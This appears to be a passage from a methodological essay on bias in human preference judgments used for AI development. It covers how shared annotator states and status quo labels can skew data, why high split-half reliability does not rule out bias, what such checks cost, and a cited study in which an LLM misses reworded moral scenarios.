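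Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that if annotators' states, such as tiredness or distress, vary independently around a stable preference, their effects fade as the dataset grows. But if one state is common for a long time and pushes judgments in the same direction, its effect remains even when annotators work separately. They propose ways to test for such a shift but do not measure one. The argument applies at least as well to status quo bias, since everyone who reads the same question sees the same rule described as current.

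High reliability doesn't show that judgments are unbiased either. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its data into random halves and found that the preferences in the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of 0.975 when the label was present and 0.966 when it was absent. Reliability would have been just as high if the label had changed what people preferred, because it would have affected both halves in the same way.

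### Do the checks cost too much?

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full testing is expensive. They estimate that repeating a few questions adds 5–10% to the cost of collecting judgments, that adding alternative wordings brings this to 15–25%, and that a research-grade study adds at least 50%. In their example, a developer pays $0.50 each for 10,000 judgments, and 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 bill.

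A label check can cost less than these figures suggest, because many of its answers replace ones the developer would have bought anyway. At the same price, 1,170 answers cost $585, and writing three fair versions of 39 questions may cost more than that. A small developer could start with one common subject, such as privacy rules, and test others only if the label affects the answers there.

Using AI models in place of human annotators would be cheaper still, but models can miss the small changes of wording that these tests depend on. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios so that their meaning changed. In one scenario, a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" instead did so "to shave him". People's average moral rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while that of GPT-4o mini, a model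 from 2024, moved only from −3.90 to −3.82. Newer models may notice the difference, but a developer would still need to pay some human annotators to compare the models' answers with theirs.
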